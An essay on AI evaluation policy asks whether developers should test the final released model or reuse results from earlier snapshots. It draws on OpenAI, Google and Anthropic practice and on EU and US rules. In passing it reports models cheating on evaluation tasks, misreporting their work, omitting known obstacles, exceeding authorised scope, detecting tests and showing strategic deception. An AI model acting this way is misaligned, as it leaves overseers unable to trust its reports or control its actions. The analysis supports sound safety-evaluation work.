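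This is the only one of the four arguments that gives a reason to believe the final version is safe. The other three explain why early testing is useful or affordable. This argument is also the hardest to make, because the developer has to know the largest plausible gain between the tested version and the final one.

METR made an argument of this type for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, looking six months ahead instead of a few weeks. It started from the model's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) and repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible starting points and growth rates. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in-house 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of the projections, which METR used as an upper limit, was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that most reasonable versions of the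 calculation would stay below 20 hours, which it considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying.

This is careful work, but it assumes the trend continues. METR wrote that it could not rule out a breakthrough in algorithms or an especially large increase in computing power that would break the trend. One model, o3, had already exceeded the projections METR made from earlier models. In 2024, after testing o1-preview, METR reported that it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do.

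By June 2026, even the starting point had become hard to measure. METR (2026) had access to the final snapshot of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a "railfree" version, and found that the model cheated on its tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if attempts that involved cheating were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That may well be right, but if evaluators have to rely on the trend instead of a measurement, they can't detect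 a break in the trend.

A helpful-only version can also give too low a starting point. SecureBio tested two snapshots of GPT-5's reasoning version, an ordinary one from 13 July 2025 and a helpful-only one from 26 July. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, the ordinary snapshot scored 53.7% and the helpful-only one 42.9%. Refusals were rare or absent on SecureBio's benchmarks, so they can't have lowered the ordinary version's score by much. The snapshots differed in date as well as training, and it isn't clear which caused the gap in scores. A developer relying on a margin would do well to test both kinds and use the higher score.

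OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it judged the model close to that threshold and applied the stronger safeguards anyway, mainly to prepare for future updates that might be more capable. For GPT-5 Pro, the same model with a setting that uses more computing power for each answer, OpenAI carried over most of its safety results without new tests but repeated the biology evaluations because the model was so close to the threshold. A small later gain in ability matters much less if the developer already assumes that the model is dangerous and protects it accordingly.

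A more capable model that is already in use can provide another kind of upper limit. In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. A late gain in Opus 4.8's capabilities would have to close the gap between the two models before it created an ability that was new to Anthropic. The comparison is reassuring only if the weaker model's safeguards are as good as the stronger one's.

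None of this works nearly as well for refusals. How often a model refuses can rise or fall from one round of training to the next, sometimes by accident. GPT-5's fast version, though newer than GPT-4o, was significantly worse at avoiding threatening hate content but better on requests about crime. Developers therefore have no trend from which to calculate how much the next round of training could weaken refusals. The only safe worst-case assumption is that the model will agree to every request, and a developer that can accept that assumption is relying on the model's lack of ability.

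The margin argument should suit persuasion studies because they measure ability, but it needs a threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 as a medium risk for persuasion in February 2025 and removed persuasion from its main framework two months later. If a snapshot moves opinions by 9 points and later training might add 2, the company can predict an effect of up to 11 points, but its framework no longer has a threshold to compare that with.

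## The case for testing the final version

A developer's claim that a model is safe enough to release is about the version people will use. Results from an earlier snapshot support that claim only if nothing important changed afterwards. A developer that tests the final version doesn't need to assume that nothing did.

The assumption that test results from an earlier version apply to the final one is weakest just before release, when the developer is usually still working on post-training. A snapshot from then may have nearly all of the final model's knowledge but still behave differently in the ways that human testers measure.

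Early test results overstate a model's risk once new safeguards are added, and understate it once the model gains new capabilities. Ahmad and colleagues give both changes as reasons why early findings become obsolete, and add that early versions may not give representative answers.

A model can become more likely to refuse dangerous requests and more capable of answering them at the same time. Suppose an early snapshot complies with 20% of dangerous requests and 10% of its answers are good enough to use, so 2% of attempts succeed. The final version complies with only 5%, but 60% of its answers are usable, so 3% of attempts succeed. A test that measured only refusals would show compliance falling by three quarters, even though the attacker's chance of success had risen by half.

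In an online contest run by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded slightly more often against OpenAI's reasoning model o1 than against the older GPT-4o. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, OpenAI attributed the difference to o1 giving better answers once an attacker had got past its defences.

### The o1 dispute

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024 with a system card. Some of o1's published scores were lower than those of o1-preview, the trial version it replaced. The industry analyst Dylan Patel said o1 was worse in many ways by OpenAI's own benchmarks. He guessed that OpenAI had compressed o1 too much or reduced its thinking time.

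An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon had a different explanation. He said OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version, and had run the danger assessments on an earlier snapshot that was worse at following instructions. He said the real o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way". When someone asked why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the card, roon answered that progress was so fast that the company had to write more of these cards. He added that the assessments were meant to certify that models were not dangerous, not to show off what they could do.

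Zvi had already drafted a review of the card when he found out that some of its results came from a different model. Some scores had puzzled him because they seemed far too low for the model he was using. He objected that OpenAI had labelled a substantially worse model's results "o1" and published them alongside the released model's results, as part of the evidence that the released model was safe to release. On 11 December he asked OpenAI which results described the released model. Two days later he had not received a substantive answer.

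The o1 system card now has a section on which versions of the model were tested. External red-teaming and the danger assessments used a "near-final" snapshot, while the other safety tests, including those for jailbreaks, used the version released on 5 December. OpenAI probably added this section after launch, because Zvi's section-by-section review of the launch text doesn't mention it.

Without the labels, even a careful reader could misread the results. Zvi noticed that o1 had declined sharply on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark, and hoped that the final version had reversed the decline. According to the card's later account, OpenAI had run that benchmark on the final version. Because METR's results were impressive, Zvi also presumed that METR had tested the final version, but its work was part of the external testing and so would have used a snapshot.

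OpenAI carried the results over because it judged that its earlier danger assessments still applied. The base model had stayed the same, and the later changes were incremental improvements from post-training, mainly in following instructions and formats.

That is a fairly good reason for a test of biological knowledge, since a little extra practice at following formats is unlikely to teach a model much virology. It is a much weaker reason for tests in which the model works as an agent and has to call software tools in exactly the right form. METR estimated that around 70% of o1's failures in its tests were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. At that rate, if a model completed 30 tasks out of 100, 49 of its 70 failures would be spurious. If a later version avoided half of those 49 failures and finished the tasks, it would score about 54, even if it knew nothing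 new about the subject.

Roon's explanation has another weakness. To certify that a model is not dangerous, a developer needs an upper bound on what it can do, and testing a snapshot that is worse than the released model can't provide one. Carrying over results from a stronger snapshot would have been conservative, like Anthropic's practice of using the best score from any snapshot. OpenAI described its danger assessments as a lower bound, but Zvi pointed out that a safety decision requires an upper bound.

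None of this shows that OpenAI gave o1 the wrong rating. The company rated it a medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a low risk for hacking and autonomy. Zvi thought a medium rating might have been right in more areas, but would have been surprised by a high one. He was more worried that the same procedure would one day give a reassuring rating to a model that didn't deserve it.

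### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

The practice of testing an earlier version of a model than the one released got wider attention in April 2025, when the Financial Times published Cristina Criddle's article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told her that the company now gave testers days for work that had once taken months. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated", according to the text reproduced in Goldbach's *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. OpenAI replied that the snapshots it tested were "basically identical" to what it launched.

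That may have been true of some models, but it is hard to reconcile with o1. Only four months earlier, roon had defended o1 by insisting that the released version was better than the one OpenAI had tested. The developer has to check for each release whether the two versions are nearly identical. The article mentions no comparison that would support OpenAI's reply.

A comparison would also need many attempts. Suppose red-teamers make 200 independent attempts on each version and 8 of them succeed against each, an attack success rate of 4%. The margin of error on the difference is about 3.8 percentage points either way, so one version could still be nearly four points easier to attack than the other. With 2,000 attempts on each version and the same success rate, the margin would shrink to about 1.2 points.

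Criddle also described a case in which OpenAI had relied on results from a much more distantly related model. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models, meaning training them further on specialised material such as virology, to find out how dangerous someone determined to misuse them could make them. It had done this only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned that without such tests companies could be underestimating the worst risks of their models. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed procedure for fine-tuning and that it was confident in its methods.

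The article also offers some support for the other side. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them recalled that some dangerous capabilities had come to light only after two months. Testers who get a few days with the final version would miss anything that takes that long to find. If the developer won't move the release date, insisting on testing the final version leaves them even less time.

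### GPT-6.1 Astra

The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a test shortly before launch can stop a release. OpenAI had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had shown more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in either respect.

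According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain also said that the new model was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. An improvement that customers would welcome may therefore have been connected to the fault that led OpenAI to pause the release.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement from early September, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A developer that relied on that result instead of testing the next point release would have expected no problems with scope, yet within a month OpenAI was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of them.

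The perfect score was also less reassuring than it looked, even for GPT-6 Astra. In simulated hacking exercises run by Britain's AISI, Astra completed supply-chain attacks outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra therefore did much better than Sol on OpenAI's test but much worse on AISI's, which was run without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Even a test of the right version can miss problems if it covers too few situations.

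The case is better evidence for testing late in development than for testing the exact final version, because a snapshot from a few weeks earlier might have shown the same faults. Rai and Mint attribute the findings to OpenAI's internal tests but don't say which snapshot was tested. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations but doesn't name them.

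OpenAI continued to release other models, updating GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October. On 26 October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, and on 17 November it released the next Astra model, GPT-6.2. In the meantime, the company had briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reports that the pause followed an incident with a different model.

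The replacement had a related fault. In the summary of OpenAI's tests that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra anyway and said it was investigating the cause. The company presumably considered this fault less serious, and a late test can't determine how serious a fault must be to block a release.

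GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Testing the final version avoids differences between versions, but the results will still be too favourable if the model behaves better when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use.

### Every repair makes a new version

The main objection to testing *only* the final version is that the developer learns about problems when they are hardest to fix, and fixing them produces a new model that nobody has tested.

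OpenAI, for example, adjusted GPT-6.2's refusals after the model's resistance to jailbreaks had worsened. Some attacks that had worked before would then have stopped working, and nobody could have known which without trying them again. Thezvi considered the problem only partly mitigated. Stricter refusals also have drawbacks. Infobae reports that OpenAI's tighter restrictions on cybersecurity requests hinder some legitimate research and make the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

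Less than a week later, on 23 November, OpenAI began introducing a variant of GPT-6.2 for everyday conversation in ChatGPT. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* describes it as more resistant to jailbreaks but slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests in difficult cases. On harmful prompts that combined text and images, it did better than GPT-6 Sol overall but slightly worse on extremism. A red-teamer who specialised in extremist propaganda would have had reason to test the model again, even though most of the scores had improved.

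How long a strict rule would delay a release depends mainly on how often testers find something serious. Suppose each round of testing takes *T* weeks, each repair takes *R* weeks, and the chance that a round turns up a problem requiring repair is always *p*. If the developer must repeat the whole test after every repair, then

expected time until release = (*T* + *pR*) / (1 − *p*)

If each round of testing takes four weeks, each repair takes two, and each round has an even chance of finding a serious problem, a developer needs 10 weeks on average to reach a version that passes. There is also a one-in-eight chance that three rounds won't be enough. If earlier testing has removed most of the problems and the chance of finding one is only 20% per round, the average falls to 5.5 weeks. In practice that chance should decline from one round to the next as the developer fixes faults, though a hurried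 repair can introduce new ones. A developer that has to test the final version therefore has a strong reason to test earlier versions too.

A strict rule that any change restarts the test could make the released model less safe. Suppose that on day 20 of a 28-day test, staff discover a moderate weakness that they could repair in an afternoon. Repairing it would delay the release by 20 days, so some developers would leave it alone. The rule could exempt small repairs, but somebody would then have to decide which repairs are small, and developers would want theirs to qualify to avoid the delay.

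The objection is a good argument against a rule that forbids earlier testing or demands a complete repeat after every change, but it doesn't justify never checking the repaired model. If a developer changes a model's refusals because attackers were getting past them, it can no longer rely on the old results about refusals.

### Freezing the model before release

One partial answer is for the developer to freeze the model, its settings and its safeguards for a period before release. Zvi wondered how long OpenAI had "locked" o1 before release, and whether anyone had tested the locked version.

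A freeze would have helped in that case. The late improvements to o1 made it better at following instructions and don't appear to have been urgent safety fixes. OpenAI could have saved them for the next update, or included them and delayed the launch to repeat the danger assessments. A freeze of about a week is evidently practical, since METR had the final snapshot of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for a week before it sent OpenAI its preliminary report.

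But a freeze prevents only optional changes. If testers find a fault too serious for the model to be released, the developer has to end the freeze and repair the model, and the repaired version is untested. A second freeze is tolerable if the test takes a week but very expensive if it takes two months.

Freezing a model for the whole of a persuasion study is impractical. A study with three weeks of conversations and a follow-up a month later takes about 49 days. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after announcing that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so a freeze that long would have left one day to produce the new model. Doing the follow-up after release would shorten the freeze to three weeks, which is still longer than most outside testers have had with any version.

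A freeze on changes to the model also ends on the day of release. Ahmad and colleagues note that models and systems change quite often once they are in use, and that a red-teaming campaign run at one time may underestimate the risks of an updated version. After the first update, people are using a version that the earlier tests did not cover, as they would be if the model had changed shortly before launch.

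A developer might do better to freeze the model first and its external safeguards later. Researchers could begin a persuasion study as soon as the model stopped changing, because a later change to an external filter would not alter how well the model argues. Red-teamers could examine the model's refusals at the same time and test the complete product once the filters were ready. That second test would still be necessary because filters can provide much of the protection. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, they initially provided nearly all the protection against one kind of biological request. If somebody discovered a new jailbreak in the meantime, the developer could try to block it with a filter without changing the model. If that didn't work, the developer would have to retrain the model and decide how much of the persuasion study and the red-teaming to repeat.

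## The case for repeating only after a material change

A late repair doesn't oblige a developer to repeat every test. It can measure how far the model has moved since the full tests and repeat the slow ones only if the difference is large enough to matter. As a procedure, this position has five steps:

1. The developer runs the full tests, including those that need people, on a nearly finished version.
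2. It runs automated tests on each later candidate for release.
3. Staff compare the candidate with the version that had the full tests and judge whether the change is material.
4. If they judge that it isn't, they give the candidate a short re-test, looking for signs that the old results no longer hold.
5. If they find no such signs, the company releases the model. Otherwise it repeats the full tests, as it also does after a material change.

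The procedure can save a lot of time. Suppose the full tests take six weeks, a short re-test takes one, and the developer releases a model and five updates in a year. Full tests for all six would take 36 weeks. If only one update needs them, the developer spends six weeks on the first model, five on short re-tests and six on the repeat, or 17 in all. The developer saves more time when it finds fewer material changes, and its own staff make that judgement.

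### How Google tested Gemini 3 Pro

Google followed this procedure closely in one area when it tested Gemini 3 Pro, its flagship model of November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares the model with "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm if nobody took precautions. Google also sets slightly lower alert thresholds to warn when a model is getting close.

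Google ran its full set of tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on "a similar earlier version". Experts worked through attack scenarios stage by stage, trying to get information that would help an attacker more than a web search would. They found that the model mostly saved time by summarising public material. Its answers on nuclear questions were generally accurate and usable, but contained little new information.

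Google then compared the two versions with its automated benchmarks, which cover areas such as reasoning, coding and languages, and found no "material capability change". As a precaution, it ran limited extra weapons tests on the final version to look for changes that would warrant a full re-evaluation. It did not find enough evidence to justify one, so it did not repeat the full set.

Other parts of the assessment followed different rules.

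| Test | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Full weapons tests, including expert red-teaming | An earlier version, with limited extra tests on the final one |
| Laboratory trial with novices | Older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Testing by outside groups | An earlier version |
| Stealth and awareness of being an AI in a particular setting | An earlier version |
| Multiple-choice biology and chemistry questions | Several versions, including the final one |
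| Hacking challenges | Several versions, including the final one |
| AI research tasks | Several versions, including the final one |
| Manipulation study with people | Several versions, including the final one |

Google has manipulation results for the final version, even though the study needed 610 human participants. Those results did not differ significantly from the ones for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The weapons experts, by contrast, tested only the earlier version. So not every human test is too slow to repeat, even at Google, which gives the clearest example of carrying results over from an earlier version.

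Google DeepMind doesn't give the date of the earlier version, describe the training that separated it from the final one, or say how large a change would have been material. It also doesn't describe the limited extra tests, so although they may have been thorough, a reader can't tell how large a change they would have missed.

Applying an earlier version's results to the final version is more convincing for some findings than for others. Outside testers found that the earlier version had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its own situation. Google had measured those abilities on an earlier version too. A benchmark comparison is fairly good evidence that they hadn't increased sharply, but poor evidence about whether the final version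 was more or less inclined to deceive.

### The laboratory trial

Google also considered preliminary results from a trial that did not test any version of Gemini 3. Panoplia Laboratories ran the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated it and provided some of the funding. Novices attempted laboratory work related to a biological threat, some with help from language models (including Gemini 2.5 Pro) and others with only the internet.

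Nobody could repeat a trial of this kind for every point release, and an old trial is still worth using after an update. Written advice often fails in the laboratory because the novice lacks practical skill. How much the advice helps therefore depends partly on the novice's skill, which doesn't change when the company updates the model. Google DeepMind uses the trial in roughly this way, as a signal of how information from a model translates into physical work.

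The trial is much less useful as a measurement of Gemini 3 Pro itself. A reassuring result from an older model is harder to apply to a newer one than an alarming result is. If novices had gained a lot from the older model, they would probably have gained at least as much from a more capable one with similar safeguards, but if they had gained nothing, the newer model might still have helped them. Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Google's previous best model on a benchmark about cloning DNA, though its score did not change significantly on one about solving problems in virology experiments.

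### What Google did with later models

Google's procedure has varied since then. In April 2025, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, worried that this might leave out fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the original model.

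For the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, Google relied on the results for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* gives Flash's lower capability as one reason. As with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the more capable model sets an upper limit, so Google didn't need to show that the two Gemini models were similar.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, got a full evaluation even though it was a point release. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the company tests at fixed intervals and also whenever it detects a significant jump in capability. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than Gemini 3 Pro on a range of benchmarks, so it very likely met the second condition.

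Google DeepMind tested the model mainly in Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power on each answer. Testing only the strongest setting saves work, but its results serve as an upper limit for the ordinary setting only if it is strongest at everything. Deep Think mode was not stronger at hacking. The model did considerably worse in that mode after Google DeepMind adjusted for the extra computing, and even with a great deal of computing it showed no more ability than without the mode. The company had tested both settings in this area because earlier models had already crossed the alert threshold. If it had tested only Deep Think mode, it could have underestimated the model's hacking ability.

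By September 2026, Google was again carrying results over from one version to the next. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) bases its conclusion about severe risks on tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had reached none of the levels in the company's framework. Google judged that version 3.8 was unlikely to reach any of them either, because it had no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance in the relevant areas.

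Specialist teams outside the development group did red-team Gemini 3.8 Flash. They checked child safety and other content rules and found that it performed about as well as 3.7 or better. Google had done the same for 3.1 Pro. The company therefore already repeats human red-teaming for point releases, but only for the ordinary harms that its content rules cover. It carries over earlier results for the gravest risks, probably because that testing requires scarce experts, even though a mistake there would do more harm.

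Google evaluated Gemini 4 Argon directly in autumn 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes independent outside testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation, and separate sections on resistance to jailbreaks. The procedure prescribes a full assessment of this kind for a large step. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon, which builds on Argon, launched two weeks after it and beat rival models in cybersecurity by fairly wide margins. Google first gave Carbon only to selected security companies, partly so that testing could continue before wider release. A restricted launch like this allows time for human tests that could not fit into two weeks.

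### The GPT-5 "pro" setting

A developer can also change what a model does without further training. GPT-5 Pro is GPT-5's reasoning version, set to work on a problem along several lines at once. OpenAI repeated its biology tests for Pro but carried over most other results from the ordinary setting. In the system card, it justified carrying them over by calling them "strong proxies".

OpenAI was right to make an exception for biology, where the model was already near the danger threshold. No single number can define a "material" change for every risk, even when the developer is comparing the same two systems.

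The decision is less secure for refusals. Suppose, for illustration, that a model complies with a dangerous request 2% of the time, and that the stronger setting generates eight independent answers and shows the user the most helpful one. If any compliant answer ranked above a refusal, the user would get one in 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, of attempts. OpenAI may well select answers in a way that avoids this, or even favours refusals. But selecting among answers can change the system's behaviour even when the model's training has not changed.

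OpenAI at least disclosed its decision for GPT-5 Pro. When it released the earlier o3-pro without a system card, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company, objected that developers call these documents "system cards" because the model isn't all that matters. If OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would have been similar and it had other launches to prepare, he wrote, "they should just say that". He wanted companies to admit when they hadn't repeated a test, because he thought cut corners and groupthink were becoming more dangerous, but he didn't ask them to repeat every test. Zvi also wanted the charts to include o3-pro's own results.

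OpenAI has given a more specific reason for one group of models, which it fine-tuned from its open models to classify content. In *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, it applied its earlier worst-case estimates to these models because it had trained them without any additional biological or cybersecurity data. It still ran new safety tests of how they behave in chat, although it had designed them for another job. An outsider can evaluate OpenAI's reason for reusing the estimates because the company said what the extra training left out. The reason would be weaker if that training had improved general reasoning, which could help with biology even without biological data.

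### What company policies require

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all once published numerical triggers for new testing. The first version of Google's framework, from May 2024, set a goal of evaluating models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power (training computation adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set the trigger at a doubling of effective computing power. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set it at a fourfold increase, or six months' accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods.

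The current policies rely mainly on judgement. There are good reasons to abandon a threshold based on computing power, since a short round of post-training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. But nobody outside the company can check whether a change was "meaningful", whereas an outsider with the right data could have checked whether computing power had passed a sixfold increase.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first general release. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance, and Google also believes that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. The Gemini 3 Pro report had described only the condition about capabilities and performance. On a plain reading, a later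 version can now improve materially without needing another full assessment, as long as Google thinks its earlier reasoning still holds.

To apply the first condition, staff look at a version's origin, size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. For the second, they may run lighter versions of the tests for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind doesn't require human red-teaming or a persuasion study at this stage, but it mentions red-teaming as a way to test safeguards. It also includes harmful manipulation among its risks, with a level it labels exploratory.

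Under the framework, staff compare each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, which needn't be the last one released. This is very sensible because small gains can add up. Suppose a company treated gains under five points as immaterial, and five updates in a row each gained four. Comparing each update with its predecessor would never trigger a full test, though the fifth would be 20 points better than the model that experts had examined. Comparing each with that model would trigger a full test at the second update, when the total gain reached eight points.

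OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and changes in how people can use an existing model if earlier reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. OpenAI runs automated evaluations first and may follow them with expert red-teaming and laboratory studies. The company's governance framework of May 2026 keeps this order. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI first used the April 2025 framework for o3 and o4-mini, and the group found that neither model reached the High level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

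In the same revision, OpenAI limited its commitment to test fine-tuned versions to models whose weights it would release. Weights are the numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can retrain it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who had criticised the company's limited fine-tuning tests, noticed that OpenAI had left this change out of its list of changes. Because the revised framework no longer tracked persuasion as a risk, no increase in a model's persuasive ability would trigger new testing under it.

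Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, puts less weight on individual releases. The company publishes a Risk Report covering its models together every three to six months. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must discuss how that model changes the assessment. This schedule ensures that overall risk is reassessed even if each release was a small step, but it doesn't guarantee that people will test any particular version.

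### What the laws require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the broadest trigger. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before putting one of the most powerful models on the market, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment and sends a report to the European Commission's AI Office. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined.

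Google's second condition closely resembles this wording, but the code's examples cover more than capability. They include new tools, more computing power for each answer, and material changes in a model's propensities (what it tends to do), for instance through further post-training. A model that had become easier to talk into helping an attacker could therefore require a new report even if its benchmark scores hadn't changed. The code accepts lighter tests, such as automated ones, at intermediate points in a model's life. For the full assessment, it lists red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people among the suitable methods, but doesn't require either in every case. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory has to assess.

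California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates disclosure more than testing. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law lets each large developer decide what counts as "substantially modified" but requires it to explain in its framework how it decides. The law doesn't require human red-teaming or a statement of which model snapshot the testers used.

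New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for others to replicate them, which would be difficult without a record of the model version tested. Later amendments based the act largely on California's law, including the requirement for a public report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, and put a new state office in charge of overseeing it.

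| Rule | What triggers new testing or reporting | Are human tests named? | Who decides? | What must be public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's framework, version 3.1 | A material gain that could undermine the case for accepting the risk | Red-teaming, as one way to test safeguards | Google's internal governance bodies | No duty to name the version tested |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | A frontier release, a large unexpected gain or a significant change in use | Yes, as possible follow-ups | Company leaders, with internal advice | Findings for major releases |
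| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | A regular schedule, or a significantly more capable model | Left to the company's judgement | Anthropic, with outside review of some reports | Risk Reports, with redactions |
| EU code of practice | A material change in capabilities, propensities or use | Yes, as examples of suitable methods | The developer, supervised by the AI Office | Summaries where necessary |
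| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model (reporting only) | No | The developer, by its own published criteria | The framework and summaries of assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | No | The developer, overseen by a state office | Much the same as in California |

None of these rules would require a developer to repeat a persuasion study or an expert red-teaming campaign for a point release that it considers minor. The EU code comes closest, because it covers propensities and an official can challenge the developer's reasoning.

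### Disclosing which version was tested

Readers can check a decision to carry results over only if they know which version each result came from. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared what eight AI companies disclose about their tests. In its section on biological and chemical risks, it reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and apparently the Chinese company Z.ai ran their final rounds of safety evaluations on the version they released. It does not say this about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Meta's Llama 4.

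This comparison is useful but lenient, because "final rounds" allows for a great deal of earlier testing on other versions. The institute's note lists GPT-5 for OpenAI, and SecureBio had tested two snapshots of GPT-5 from the month before launch. The note can be correct even if some of the outside evidence comes from an older model.

xAI's practice has changed since Grok 4 Fast, which it tested only as a near-final snapshot. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company attributes its results to the final deployed version unless it states otherwise, which is clearly better. But it gave outside evaluators an early snapshot for their tests of its refusal policy. Refusals are among the easiest things for late training to change, so the outsiders had the version least suited to their question.

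Outside testers sometimes disclose more than developers do. In a summary of its work on an OpenAI model, SecureBio reports that "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2" scored 52.0% on a virology test and never refused. A reader still needs the developer to explain how that checkpoint relates to the product.

Even the name of a released model doesn't identify a fixed version. OpenAI warns in *GPT-5.5 Instant* that the scores it gives for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the scores published at launch. This is a fair way to compare products available today, but it also means that a model can stop matching its system card while keeping the same name. Putting a dated identifier beside every result would solve most of the problem and take developers almost no effort.

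### The developer judges its own change

The main objection to this position is that the party that most wants to avoid a repeat decides whether a change is material. Calling a change material may delay the launch by weeks and require another round of expensive experts. Even if staff are honest, most people will find the harmless explanation of an ambiguous result more persuasive when a launch is close.

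Developers can reasonably answer that they know what they changed in training, and that an outside judge would have to depend on them for that information. They could still reduce the problem by writing down before the comparison what result would count as material, and by showing the comparison to whoever did the original tests. Current policies instead leave a lot of room for overall judgement. Zvi gives this approach a qualified defence in *Gemini 4 Argon*. He thinks the major laboratories' practical decisions have seemed reasonable so far, but that such assessments fail completely without a strong safety culture, and that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

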